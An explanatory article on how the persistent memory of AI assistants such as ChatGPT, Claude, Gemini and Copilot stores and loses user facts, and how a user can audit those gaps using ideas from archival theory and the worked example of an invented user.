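# What AI assistants' memories leave out, and how to find the gaps

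## How an assistant's memory is made

An AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini runs on a language model, which by itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. The companies have therefore added persistent memory, which is information about a user that the assistant keeps after a conversation ends and can use in later ones. Much of this memory consists of notes that a model writes about the user. The notes are selective, and a fact can go missing at several points between the user's remark and a later answer.

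On a Monday in November 2026, Marta, an invented user, types to Claude that the deadline for her grant report has moved to the 30th. On Wednesday, while asking Claude for recipes, she mentions that she has coeliac disease. On Friday, in a video meeting where ChatGPT is taking notes, she says in passing that her co-author will be away all December.

The next week Marta asks Claude to plan her work and her dinners. The new deadline will probably be in the plan. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, which announced the current system, gives almost the same example, in which a user mentions once that a deadline has moved and the next conversation starts from the new date. But the deadline could be missing if Marta switched memory off for Monday's chat, or if the model treated the remark as trivial and didn't save it.

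Claude is more likely to get the dinners wrong, because by default it saves nothing about health. Health is a designed exclusion, meaning a kind of information that a product's rules keep out of its memory. Marta can turn this exclusion off in the settings, but the change applies only to what she says afterwards. If she makes it in December, her November remark still won't be saved. The remark is still in Wednesday's chat, and on a paid plan she can ask Claude to search for it, but if she doesn't think to ask, Claude may suggest pasta.

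Her aside about the co-author is the detail least likely to be saved. ChatGPT's Meetings plugin writes a summary with action items and, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, deletes the audio once the notes are ready. If the notes don't mention December, ChatGPT has no recording to check.

### From remark to answer

An assistant can remember only the information that reaches its memory system. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the product's help page, lists past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, depending on plan and region. Users can keep a conversation out of memory by using a temporary chat in ChatGPT or an incognito chat in Claude. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists some less obvious exclusions: tasks that Claude's Cowork tool runs on the user's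 own computer, and any chat in which Claude has drawn on linked bank accounts.

Typed words go into the conversation log, the word-for-word record of what the user and the assistant wrote. The products keep this log separate from the memory, though people tend to treat the two as one thing. A Claude chat with memory off leaves no notes, but it stays in the user's history, where a later search can find it. When a user deletes a chat, Claude keeps the notes it made from that chat, and ChatGPT keeps any separate saved memory. A note can therefore remain after the only evidence for it is gone, leaving nothing to check it against.

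Extraction is the step in which a model picks facts out of a conversation and writes them down. Each stored note, usually a sentence or a short paragraph, is a memory entry. The developer Simon Willison (2024) described the simple mechanism behind the first version of ChatGPT's memory in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. OpenAI had given the model a tool called "bio" and told it to send the tool any information to remember; the text then appeared in later conversations. Extraction loses detail even when it works. For example, "The deadline is the 30th, because the auditors asked for another month" easily becomes "Grant report due November 30", which omits the reason for the date.

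Notes pile up, contradict each other and go out of date. Consolidation is the later step in which a model merges, updates, shortens or rewrites them. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's June 2026 account of its current system, gives the example of a note about a trip, which changes from "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July ..." once the date has passed. This update keeps the note accurate, but a model can also make a note worse by rewriting it badly.

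Extraction and consolidation can fail separately, and assistants differ in which one causes their errors. *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) describes the error analysis from LongMemEval, a benchmark that asks questions about long chat histories. ChatGPT, running on the older model GPT-4o, often recorded the relevant fact early and then altered it while compressing the history. Most of the errors by Coze, another assistant, came from sessions where it had failed to record the fact. ChatGPT's memory has changed a good deal since then, so the finding is better evidence that the two faults are distinct than that ChatGPT still alters facts in this way.

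During retrieval, the system selects stored material to show the model for a new answer, and only the stored material it selects can affect the reply. OpenAI states that ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response, but looks for context when that is likely to improve the answer. According to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, Gemini similarly decides for each request whether custom instructions, past chats or connected apps could help. Both systems have to guess from the request what is relevant. Marta's question about dinner has an obvious link to coeliac disease. The link is less obvious if she asks why she has been so tired lately, but missing it would matter more.

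The last step is the memory summary, an overview of stored information that a product shows its user, which may not include everything stored. ChatGPT's summary can leave out details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary", or drawn from sources that the product does not list individually. A detail missing from that summary may therefore still be stored. Anthropic states that Claude's settings page, by contrast, shows everything Claude remembers, organized by topic, for the user to read and edit.

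### The main designs

Real products mix several designs, but it helps to consider them separately because each loses content at a different point. Kfir and Kfir ask whether a memory system stores something other than the original when it writes, whether it keeps the original at all, and whether the model sees only a chosen part when it answers. The table applies these three questions to the designs in or near consumer use.

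| Design | Example | Does the original text survive? | Where content can drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of saved facts | ChatGPT from 2024 | In the chat history, until the user deletes the chat; the first version could not consult it | At extraction; later, as entries go stale |
| Profile rewritten in the background | ChatGPT from April 2025; Claude's daily summary | In the chat history, until the user deletes the chat | At each rewriting, and again at retrieval |
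| Topic files | Claude from August 2026 | In the chat history, until the user deletes the chat | At extraction, and when the model or the user edits a file |
| Search over past chats | Claude from August 2025 | Yes; the search works on the text itself | At retrieval, when the search misses the passage or cannot reach it |
| Word-for-word storage | MemPalace; the KV-LTM proposal | Yes, within whatever limit the system sets on storage | At retrieval, or in the model's reading of a long text |

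In the third column, the original survives for the products in the first three rows because the company keeps the user's chat history anyway. Some developers' tools don't keep that history. Mem0, a memory system that builders can add to their own assistants, replaces the dialogue with extracted facts and doesn't store the original wording or the reasons behind a fact.

An assistant can't always read text that has been kept. In 2024, ChatGPT users could scroll back to any of their past conversations, but ChatGPT could draw only on its list of saved memories. OpenAI now compares using that version to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot the rest.

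Search uses the chats as they were written, so nothing is lost in rewriting, but it finds a passage only if someone asks in words that lead to it. Claude can search all of a user's chats outside projects (folders for related work), or the chats inside one particular project, but not both in the same search. If Marta had announced her new deadline inside a project, a search from an ordinary chat would not find it, however well she phrased the request.

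An assistant could keep every word and have the model read it all, but the model would have to reread the archive for each question, which takes a lot of computation. The text itself takes little space. Kfir and Kfir estimate that a user who produces 30,000 tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that models process) generates about 49 megabytes of text in a year, less than a short video. To avoid the rereading, they propose storing, next to each session's text, the intermediate results that a model computes while reading it. They estimate that these results would take up between 0.34 and 3.6 terabytes per user per year. They have calculated the resources this would need but have not yet measured whether it improves the answers. MemPalace also keeps full transcripts, but it searches an index instead of rereading them all, so it has the weakness of search.

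Gemini, for example, combines these parts. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains that a user can type facts into Gemini's settings or ask it in a chat to remember something. Gemini can separately refer to earlier conversations, so an answer may include a fact that isn't on the saved list.

### How ChatGPT and Claude changed

Both products have replaced their memory designs within about two years, so an audit of an account that is a few years old partly covers systems that no longer exist.

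OpenAI began testing memory with a small group in February 2024 and launched it in April. At first ChatGPT wrote entries only during a conversation, usually in response to a strong cue such as "remember that", though it could also pick up details unprompted. In an example from OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a parent mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT then suggests a jellyfish in a party hat for the birthday card. From September 2024, a notice told users when ChatGPT had updated its memory and linked to the full list. Saved entries got little upkeep, however. An FAQ quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* describes someone whose memory held both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle".

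In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through many past chats and writes a profile of the user without being asked to remember anything. Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, used a specially worded prompt to see his own profile. It had sections on how he likes his answers, notable past topics and facts about his life, followed by usage data that included his average message length. It placed him in Half Moon Bay, California, and repeatedly mentioned his fondness for pelicans, though he objected that he has other interests. Drawing on an investigation by Johann Rehberger, he concluded that ChatGPT inserted the whole profile into every new chat. He had already seen the effect when he asked for a picture of a dog in a pelican costume and ChatGPT added a Half Moon Bay sign that he had not requested. Willison thought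 the details in the profile were fairly well chosen, but he disliked losing the list that he could read and prune.

OpenAI says dreaming was never good enough to stand alone during this period, so it ran alongside the saved list. The system that began rolling out on June 4, 2026 is built on dreaming. Memories now update automatically, paying users get twice the capacity, and a summary page shows the highlights. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% on OpenAI's internal tests. Where the option is available, users can switch back to the old list, now called "legacy" saved memories.

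Some of them did prefer it. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread Deltarune opened on OpenAI's forum, users who had stored exact working instructions said they got back only the gist. One poster worried that a detailed set of entries on medication, supplements and follow-up dates might shrink to "the user has insomnia and uses sleep medication". An OpenAI representative replied that the summary was not meant to replace saved memories. The poster was describing a risk, and the summary page alone could hardly prove an actual loss, since it may omit details that ChatGPT still holds. The complaints about instructions that stopped working are stronger evidence, but a reader of the thread can't tell whether the instructions were gone from the store or had failed to reach the model.

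In August 2025, Claude gained the ability to search old chats when a user asked. Willison (2025), in *Claude Memory*, reports Shlok Khemani's finding that every conversation began blank and that Claude worked from the raw chat history, without model-written summaries. Willison liked that he could see Claude's searches on screen.

That soon changed when Anthropic launched automatic memory, first for business customers on September 11, 2025, going by the date of SiliconANGLE's report (2025), and then for individual subscribers, starting in October. Anthropic's *Bringing memory to Claude* describes a single summary that the user could view and edit, plus a separate memory for each project. Claude rebuilt the summary every 24 hours, so if a deadline changed in the morning, a new chat that afternoon might not include the change unless the user had told Claude to remember it.

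On August 25, 2026, Anthropic replaced the summary with topic files that Claude writes during the conversation, according to *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat* (McNeal, 2026). A few business customers still have the old version. Anthropic moved existing users' memories into the new format and gave users until September 9 to export their old memory and paste back whatever Claude seemed to have forgotten, so it evidently expected that some content might be lost. If Marta missed that date, she can no longer export her old memory to compare it with the new one.

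### Four ways for a fact to be missing

Archivists use the term "archival silence" for a gap in records that results from how people make, keep or use them. A page left blank because nothing happened is not an archival silence.

Applied to an assistant, the term covers four situations that look identical to a user who gets an answer with something missing.

A fact may never have become a memory entry, as with Marta's illness and her remark about the co-author's absence. A search can recover the illness because it is in the conversation log, but if the meeting notes left out the absence, she has to supply it again. When a user turns ChatGPT's memory off and later on again, it may build new memories from chats still in the history, while Claude does not add conversations that took place while memory was paused.

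A memory can lose facts it once held, either through rewriting or because of ordinary settings. A Claude user who turns off the storage of sensitive topics also loses the sensitive entries already there. Some organizations limit how long they keep chats, and under Anthropic's newest arrangements that limit can also apply to memory. Claude then deletes all or part of any entry that hasn't been updated within that period. This rule is most likely to remove facts that rarely change, such as a chronic illness or a parent's name, because their entries may need no update for years.

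A fact may also be in the store but not be retrieved for a particular answer. The user can check by asking directly, "What do you know about my diet?" A correct reply means the fact was available, though it may have come from a search of old chats, which the question itself can trigger, rather than from memory. Claude shows this search on screen, and the user can turn search off in the settings and ask again in a new chat. ChatGPT lists sources under some answers but warns that the list may not include every factor.

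Finally, an assistant may use a fact that it doesn't show on the page where users check its memory. Willison's 2025 profile worked this way, and ChatGPT's current summary may also omit facts that ChatGPT uses. If the summary doesn't mention a user's old job, ChatGPT may still have that fact stored.

Confusing these situations makes the count unreliable. An auditor starts with a reference list of facts the memory should hold. Coverage is the share of that list the memory holds, and the omission rate is one minus coverage. If the list has 40 facts and the memory summary shows 24 of them, coverage appears to be 60%. If direct questions bring out six more, and the auditor can rule out that the assistant found them by searching old chats, coverage is at least 75% and the omission rate at most 25%. Neither figure measures grounding, which is how well the user's statements support what the memory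 contains. A memory could have an entry for all 40 facts and still wrongly list Marta's deadline as the 13th.

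## Deciding what counts as a gap

Someone has to choose the 40 facts before anyone can count the missing 16. If Marta lists every remark she has made to Claude, almost any memory will look poor, but if she copies her list from Claude's settings page, coverage will be 100%. Archivists have argued about a similar choice since the First World War left governments with more paper than they could store, and an auditor can learn a lot from their arguments.

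### Where silences enter a record

In *Silencing the Past* (1995), which is mainly about Haiti and Columbus, the anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot named four moments at which silences enter history. When people make sources, they record some events and not others. Someone then assembles some of those sources into an archive, and a historian retrieves some of the archive's facts to write a narrative. Finally, people look back and decide what mattered, which Trouillot called the moment of retrospective significance.

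Trouillot separated the moments because silences that arise at different moments need different remedies. To tell the story of a forgotten colonel in the Haitian Revolution, a former slave, he only had to rearrange evidence already in the documents he studied. He had no new facts about the revolution as a whole, so he compared historians' accounts with the attitudes of the time to show how an event that contemporaries found unthinkable came to seem unimportant to later writers.

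In an assistant's memory, the sources are the conversations. Marta has never told Claude that her father moved into a care home in October, so no later step can recover that fact. The making of archives corresponds to extraction, and the making of narratives corresponds to retrieval and the answer that follows, such as a plan for a week of dinners. Retrospective significance is closest to consolidation, in which a model assigns an overall meaning to old material, as it did with Willison's pelicans.

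The order is slightly off, because many of the answers come after consolidation. Trouillot probably would have accepted this, since he called the moments conceptual tools and warned that they overlap in real time.

Two other differences matter more. Marta can correct the record herself, whereas Trouillot's colonel was long dead, and her omission is easier to repair than most historical silences. She can read her memory page, see that her illness isn't there and type it in again. But she can object only to what she notices, and she most easily notices what the product shows her. Her co-author, who also appears in these conversations, can't see the page.

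In Trouillot's account, many people produce history, including politicians, students, film-makers and unpaid field workers, so one person may notice what another left out. An assistant's notes get less of this checking because the company's models write, rewrite and select them, and are also their main readers. If Claude suggests pasta without accounting for Marta's coeliac disease, the suggestion goes into the log, and a model that later takes notes from the log could treat it as evidence that Marta eats wheat. Nobody except Marta is likely to catch the mistake.

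Trouillot's term "silencing" also needs to be used carefully. Overland's *Silencing the past* (2020) quotes his comparison of silencing a fact to fitting a silencer on a gun, which implies that somebody does it. The term fits a company's written rule against saving health information, but it fits a model's failure to pick up a passing remark much less well. Finding a gap doesn't show an auditor that anyone is to blame for it.

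### Who should do the selecting

Archivists call deciding what is worth keeping appraisal. Sir Hilary Jenkinson, the leading English authority on archives between the wars, thought that archivists should not do it. According to Tschan (2002), in *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal*, Jenkinson knew that some records would have to be destroyed, because the First World War had produced roughly as many as Britain's Public Record Office then held. But he valued old papers as evidence because clerks had kept them for their own business, with no thought of future historians. He believed that an archivist who picked out the important ones would add "an element of his personal judgment" and spoil this impartiality. In his view, only the office that created the papers could legitimately destroy them, and only for its own practical reasons.

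Jenkinson's "Golden Rule" for those offices was that if an accident wiped out the entire staff, a successor should be able to read the files and carry on with the least possible inconvenience. The files would then serve as "a convenient form of artificial memory", a phrase that also fairly describes the memory features OpenAI and Anthropic now offer.

He would presumably have kept Marta's whole conversation log and left every deletion to her. He would have distrusted extraction, because the model selects notes for their use in future answers. An auditor can still use his rule for offices. Marta can apply it by copying out Claude's memory, giving it to an assistant that has never dealt with her, and asking that assistant to take over the grant report. Anything she has to explain again in the first ten minutes may belong on the list of missing facts.

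Theodore Schellenberg of the US National Archives took the opposite view. Jenkinson called his ideas on selection "dangerous", and Schellenberg called Jenkinson "an old fossil". Tschan notes that the US federal government created seven times as many records between 1930 and 1952 as in all its earlier history. Schellenberg thought that archivists had to choose what to keep, and that they should judge records by their value, including their value to people other than those who made them.

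Schellenberg's *Informational Values* (1956) gives three tests for the information in public records. The first is uniqueness, meaning whether any other source has the same information in as full and usable a form. The second is form, which includes how much information the records hold in a small space and how easily someone else could use them. Importance comes last because Schellenberg regarded it as "imponderable", whereas the archivist can establish the other two by looking.

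Marta can apply these tests with little change. Her new deadline is also in an email from the funder, so a missing entry matters little if her assistant can read her email. Her remark about coeliac disease may be the only record of the illness that Claude could ever access. The remark also does well on the test of form, because its four words affect every recipe, restaurant and travel plan she will ask about. Schellenberg saw no point in keeping records for very unlikely users, and Marta likewise needn't list facts for requests she will never make.

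The Canadian archivist Terry Cook thought both men started in the wrong place. By one estimate from the mid-1980s, each archivist responsible for Canada's government records had the equivalent of two million books to appraise every three years, far too much to judge by reading. *Building an Archives* (Cook, 1996) defends an approach called macro-appraisal, in which "the last thing an archivist does in appraising records is to appraise records". The archivist first studies what an institution does, decides which of its functions most need documenting, and works out who would have had reason to write something down, and only then opens the files. Cook also asked which functions the existing records document poorly, and auditors should ask the same question.

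For Marta, the functions are what she does with her days. She runs a research project, cooks to suit an illness, teaches on Thursdays and looks after her father from a distance. If she compares Claude's memory with that list, she will see at once that her father is missing. Searching the log can't reveal a gap like this, which is the best reason to begin with Cook.

His critics had a fair point, though. Tschan quotes the archival theorist Luciana Duranti, who argued that archivists who select by function are still judging content, because they assume that an important office produces important papers. Tschan concludes that the new approach merely moved the value judgement to a higher level. Cook had to decide what mattered to Canadian society, which is hard to know. Auditing an assistant's memory of one person is easier, because Marta can say which parts of her life she wants help with, and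 if she is wrong, she is the one who lives with the result.

### What a fact loses outside its conversation

A fact can be in the memory and still have lost something Marta needs, such as its relationship to other facts. Archivists call the relationships between a record and the other records of the same activity the archival bond. The Italian archivist Giorgio Cencetti proposed the concept in 1939, according to the Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry *archival bond*. Duranti developed it in a 1997 article, excerpted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records. She distinguishes the bond, which is part of a record and determines its meaning, from context, which lies outside the record and affects how people interpret it. Identical documents therefore become different records when they are filed with different papers.

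Suppose three users' memories each contain the entry "Doesn't drink alcohol". One user said it while planning meals during a pregnancy, another while asking how to get through a wedding six months after leaving rehab, and the third while on a two-week course of antibiotics. An assistant that has only this entry can't tell when it will stop being true, or whether a joke about wine would be harmless.

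Paper records carry much of this bond in their position, since a letter in a folder sits among the letters it answers. Digital records don't, and Duranti argued in 2010, in another passage that InterPARES Trust reproduces, that a digital system must state the bond in its metadata, the stored information about a record such as its date and origin. Without that, in her view, there is no record. This standard is strict for an everyday note, such as one about somebody's dinner, but it gives the auditor more to check than the fact itself. The auditor can check whether the entry has a date, leads back to the conversation it came from, and preserves the reason.

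"Grant report due November 30" would then count as present, even though it leaves out the reason for the extension. If Marta may have to explain the extension to her department, "the auditors asked for another month" should be a separate line on the reference list. Otherwise, the missing reason is harmless.

### The objection that every record selects

Jenkinson believed that anyone who keeps some records and discards others breaks the bond among them. By that standard every archive is damaged, and there is plenty of evidence that every archive is at least very incomplete. Verne Harris, in *The archival sliver*, an account of archives in South Africa's transition from apartheid, describes archives as "constructed windows" on events and rejects the idea that they simply reflect reality. Elsewhere he calls an archive a "sliver of a sliver of a sliver" of all the documents there have been. Rodney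 Carter, in *Of Things Said and Unsaid*, explains that so little survives because the people who create records destroy many of them, archivists turn away many of the rest, and some of what they accept decays. Marta's memory entries are likewise a fraction of what she typed, which is a fraction of what she did that week.

A defender of these products would be largely right to argue that if all records are slivers, missing facts are normal and not a fault. Schellenberg's *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records* (1956) ends by arguing that destroying records selectively serves scholarship, because insignificant papers submerge the valuable ones. An assistant's memory shouldn't aim to record everything either, since an entry for every recipe Marta ever looked up could make her illness as hard to find as if it had never been recorded.

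But the argument that a memory must leave something out doesn't show that it had to leave out these particular things. A system with room for 24 facts can still keep the wrong 24. Trouillot believed that people create silences whenever they create traces. He also insisted that silences are not all equal, and the auditor's job is to sort them.

A workable test is to count an omission as a gap if it belongs to a pattern, it matters to a request the user is likely to make, and the user didn't choose it.

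Any note-taker misses things, so a pattern of missing facts reveals more about how a memory works than one lost remark does. Suppose that 10 of Marta's 40 facts concern her family and that 8 of the 16 missing facts are among those 10. If each fact had the same chance of going missing, at least eight of the missing facts would concern family in only about 1 in 220 audits, so she has good reason to suspect that the system treats family facts differently. This calculation assumes that the losses are independent, which would be wrong if all eight facts came from one chat with memory switched off. The losses would then have a single cause unrelated to family. She should also choose her categories beforehand, because somebody who tries enough ways of grouping 40 facts will eventually find a group with many missing facts by luck.

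A written rule also counts as a pattern, even if it has removed only one fact about Marta so far. Claude's default exclusion of health information removed this diagnosis and would remove her next one.

Under this condition, if a single slip loses a user's penicillin allergy, the omission doesn't count as a gap, even though it could do more harm than the rest of the list combined. The user should fix it immediately, but the audit should report it separately from the gaps because it isn't evidence about the system.

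**A likely request.** Marta can predict what she will need from the record more easily than an archivist can, because she is its future user. Jenkinson doubted that anyone could predict what historians would want, and the German archivist Hans Booms agreed. According to Tschan, Booms dismissed such attempts as "archival futurology" that required clairvoyants. Marta can scroll through the last three months of her chats and mark the requests that a missing fact would have changed. A fact that would have changed none of them can stay on the list only if the rare request that needs it is serious, as with the allergy.

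**The user did not choose the omission.** Carter borrows a distinction from feminist rhetorical theory between natural silences, which people choose, and unnatural silences, which are imposed on them through power. He writes mostly about groups that state archives have excluded, and he argues that archivists should fight imposed silence but respect people's decisions to stay out of the archive. He admits that an archivist may struggle to tell the two kinds of silence apart.

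An auditor can usually ask the user whether an omission was intended. If Marta opened an incognito chat to complain about a colleague, she meant to keep the quarrel out of memory, so its absence isn't a gap. Defaults are harder to classify. Marta never chose to keep her illness out of Claude's memory, because she didn't know that a default setting excluded it, and a company can't reasonably treat her ignorance as consent. An omission should count as chosen only if the user knew about the exclusion and left it in place, so the missing illness stops being a gap once Marta reads about the setting and decides not to change it.

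Of her November cases, the coeliac disease meets every condition of the test. The co-author's absence matters to her planning and she didn't choose to lose it, but a single aside in one meeting doesn't establish a pattern, so she would have to check the notes from several other meetings before counting it as a gap.

### Drawing up the reference list

Marta should write the list before she opens the memory page, because once she has read Claude's version of her life, she will tend to remember the things it mentions. A list made from memory alone will still leave out whatever she has forgotten. Carter quotes St Augustine's point that if we had completely forgotten something, we could not even look for it.

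*Appraisal Methodology* (Cook, 2001), guidelines drafted for the National Archives of Canada, describes a procedure for a similar problem. The archivist first forms a hypothesis about which functions matter, where the critical records are and how many would be enough, then spot-checks actual records for variance, meaning places where the files differ from what the research led the archivist to expect. According to Library and Archives Canada's *A brief history of the LAC macroappraisal methodology for government records*, this method was part of the foundation for all appraisal of government records there from 2001 to 2012, so it has been used in practice more than most archival theory.

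Marta can do the same thing in an afternoon. She writes down the five or six parts of her life where she uses an assistant or would like to. She lists the facts a replacement assistant would need from the start under each one. Then she reads about 20 randomly chosen conversations from her history and adds whatever she had forgotten. She can stop if she finds only one new fact, but if she finds a dozen, her first draft was poor and she should read more conversations.

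Each line should contain one fact. "Coeliac disease, diagnosed in 2019, and soy sauce sets it off" contains three, so a memory with only the diagnosis would score 100% if she counted the sentence as one fact and 33% if she split it. A reasonable rule is to divide a statement wherever a later request might need one part without the other. The soy sauce needs its own line, but the year probably doesn't. Beside each fact she notes when she said it, in which conversation, whether she typed or spoke it, and whether it is still true. These columns let her look for patterns later and see which facts she stated together, even if the assistant has lost the connection.

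She also has to decide what the list should contain. It could be everything she said to the assistant, what she would want it to keep, or, most broadly, what happened in her life, whether or not she ever mentioned it. A fact missing from the assistant's memory can count as a gap under one of these and not under another.

| Fact | Where Marta said it | Would she want it kept? | What to do with it |
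|---|---|---|---|
| Grant report now due on the 30th | Typed to Claude | Yes | Put it on Claude's list |
| Coeliac disease | Typed to Claude | Yes | Put it on Claude's list |
| Co-author away in December | Aloud, in a meeting where ChatGPT took notes | Yes | Put it on ChatGPT's list, marked as spoken |
| Cake for a party last spring | Typed to Claude | No, the party is over | Leave it off |
| Quarrel with a colleague | Typed in an incognito chat | No | Leave it off |
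| Father's move to a care home | Nowhere | Yes | Put it on a separate list of untold events |

What she said is the easiest baseline to check. Anyone with the conversation log can list it, and two people working separately should produce similar lists. But this baseline gives the party cake the same weight as the illness, so it penalizes a memory for sensibly leaving out minor details.

What Marta would want kept is closer to the purpose of the product, and it is the only one of the three standards that takes account of her choices. But her judgement can shift. Schellenberg warned that appraisal standards can never be precise, and a user deciding what she wants remembered will be less consistent than a trained archivist. Marta could mark the list twice, a fortnight apart, and see how many answers change. If she changes her answer on 5 of the 40 facts, a difference of two or three between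 audits isn't meaningful.

Only the baseline of what happened can reveal silences from Trouillot's first moment, when no source was created. But that baseline has no natural limit, because nobody has a list of everything that happened to Marta in a year. And Claude can hardly be blamed for not recording a move she never mentioned.

The choice of baseline changes the result a great deal. Suppose her log contains 90 separate facts and the memory has 30 of them. Coverage is then 33%. If she counts only the 40 facts she would want kept, and the memory has 24 of those, coverage is 60%. If she adds 20 events from her diary that she would have liked Claude to know about but never told it, the memory has 24 of 60, and coverage is 40%. The memory is identical in all three calculations, so a coverage figure means little unless the auditor states the baseline.

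For most audits, the 60% is the figure to use, with the 20 untold events listed separately because they need a different remedy. Changing a setting or making a correction might recover some of the 16 facts that Marta told Claude and it didn't keep, but only she can supply the 20 she never mentioned. There will be more than 20 untold events, because her diary is also incomplete. It has the date of her father's move but none of the phone calls with her brother about who would pay for it.

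## Reading the rules on what is not saved

Published rules explain why some facts are missing, and Marta can find those rules in about an hour, before she compares any conversations with memory entries. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) notes that some chatbots have separate rules for health information, children's data and connected apps. The rules vary widely between products, and some companies explain theirs much better than others.

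The exact wording of a rule matters because "never saved" and "not saved by default" call for different fixes, and a limit on what an assistant may store is different from a limit on what it may bring up. Marta should copy out each rule with the date she read it, because the companies keep revising them. OpenAI updated its memory help page around October 21, 2026. Microsoft replaced its consumer Copilot app in August but left the old app's rules online for people who hadn't updated.

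### Claude's list

The Anthropic rule that kept Marta's coeliac disease out of Claude's memory dates from August 25, 2026. By default, Claude stores nothing about health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity or "other similar areas". That last phrase presumably covers sexual orientation, but a user can't tell whether it covers a divorce or a debt. Marta should mark such facts "unclear".

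Her case is clear, because Anthropic's announcement uses a gluten allergy as its example of something Claude will remember once the user allows sensitive topics. Other diets are harder to classify. "I keep kosher" suggests a religion, while "I'm vegetarian" may be only a matter of taste. Anthropic doesn't explain how Claude treats a remark like "I don't cook with wheat". Claude could therefore remember different things about two people who need the same recipes, because they explained their diets differently.

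The first time Claude declines to save something sensitive, it shows a notice in the chat that lets the user turn the setting on. The notice appears only once. If Claude showed it to Marta in September, after a remark about an election, and she closed it without reading it, she would not have seen another when she mentioned her illness in November. The setting isn't retroactive, so turning it on may not save even the remark that triggered the notice, and she would be safer repeating it.

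Once the setting is on, Claude shows a notice each time it saves something sensitive. In out-of-date versions of the iPhone and Android apps, Claude neither shows the notice nor saves the fact, even if the user has opted in. Anthropic says that if a user declines the notice, Claude removes "any sensitive items already saved to memory". Read literally, this means that rejecting one entry about an election would also delete the entry about the illness. Marta would do better to delete only the unwanted entry in the settings.

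Claude never saves government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even on request. The help page adds financial account numbers, and the announcement adds anything that breaches Anthropic's acceptable use policy, so an auditor needs both documents. Claude tells users when it can't save something for this reason.

An auditor should also read Anthropic's list of what Claude does remember. It now includes "the people and places in your work and life". The older version of the memory focused on work and had no such item. If most of the family facts missing from Marta's memory date from before August 25, that focus is a likely cause, though it doesn't appear on any list of exclusions.

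### ChatGPT's two statements

OpenAI's current memory page lists no excluded topics. OpenAI says memory doesn't retain every detail of every conversation and warns that "Sensitive information can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT."

OpenAI's earlier wording would have led Marta to expect something different. *Your Year with ChatGPT*, an FAQ about a recap of users' 2025 chats, states that ChatGPT is "trained not to proactively remember sensitive information, such as health details", unless the user explicitly asks. The FAQ was still online in June 2026.

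Both statements can be true, because training makes a behaviour less likely without ruling it out, and anyone who asks ChatGPT to remember a diagnosis will have sensitive information in memory regardless. But the FAQ describes the old list of saved memories and may not apply to the system that began replacing that list in June. OpenAI neither repeats nor withdraws the earlier statement on its current memory page.

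ChatGPT does save sensitive details. Zannettou (2026) found in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* that 28% of 2,050 real ChatGPT memories contained personal data as defined by EU law, and Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Studie* that 35% of the participants had health details in their ChatGPT memories. If Marta told ChatGPT about her illness and its answers don't seem to reflect this, she can't attribute that to a current published rule. She should mark the fact "unexplained" and look for another cause.

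### Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI

As of August 2026, the only reason Google gave for refusing to save a fact at a user's request was a suspected violation of its terms of service. Google's rule on sensitive topics instead covers how Gemini uses information. In *Building Personal Intelligence*, Venkatachary (2026) explains how Gemini draws on Gmail, Photos and other Google services. The model aims not to make "proactive assumptions" about sensitive data such as health, though it will discuss the data if the user asks. Suppose Marta connects her Gmail, which contains a letter from her hospital. Gemini could answer a question about the letter and still plan a week of dinners without taking it into account. This would look to her like a gap in the memory, although Gemini had access to the letter.

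Venkatachary also admits that Gemini may miss a divorce or a death in the family, and might suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner. An auditor can use such lists of known problems, though they aren't rules, to decide where to look first.

Microsoft had the broadest exclusion, at least in its older consumer app. According to the app's privacy FAQ, Copilot "does not remember demographic or other sensitive data" and Microsoft filters past conversations for sensitive content. The FAQ's examples include age, gender, race, sexual orientation, health and politics. A 70-year-old who wanted an exercise plan might therefore have had to give her age every time. The exception is Copilot Health, an optional feature with a separate health profile.

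The new app arrived on August 18, 2026. Microsoft's privacy controls page for it says Copilot can recall details such as communication style, favourite topics, goals and recurring tasks. The page names no excluded topics, but it refers readers to another article on how memory works. Microsoft (2026) adds in a transparency note that Copilot can store specific facts at a user's request. These sources don't establish whether the old exclusion still applies. A user could ask Copilot to remember something mildly sensitive and then check the list of saved memories.

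In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for workplaces, administrators can switch memory off but can't restrict what type of information it saves, according to Microsoft's guidance for them. Microsoft's current instructions for users say that Copilot asks before saving something that seems important, but its help page from February 2026 describes the saving as automatic. Employees therefore can't be sure that nothing was saved just because Copilot didn't ask. Recall, Microsoft's tool for taking snapshots of a PC's screen, has its own filters.

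Meta's rule is the hardest to audit because Meta doesn't name the topics it covers. Meta warns that its assistant may save details about "certain topics" only if the user explicitly asks. When Meta AI saves a detail, it shows "Memory updated" after the message, so a user who mentions an illness and doesn't see that label has good reason to think it wasn't saved. A fact missing from the saved list can still affect answers, because Meta also personalizes them using the age and gender in a user's profile.

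The dates in the table are those of the rules or of the versions of the companies' pages that contained them.

| Product and date | What it leaves out | Default | Is the user told? | Can the gap be filled later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, August 2026 | Health, race, ethnicity, religion, politics, gender identity and similar topics | Not saved | Once, at the first declined save | Yes, if the user turns the setting on and repeats the fact |
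| Claude, August 2026 | ID and financial account numbers, criminal history, immigration status | Never saved | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT, October 2026 | No named topic; "not every detail" survives | Sensitive facts may be saved | OpenAI promises no notice of an omission | Usually, by telling ChatGPT again |
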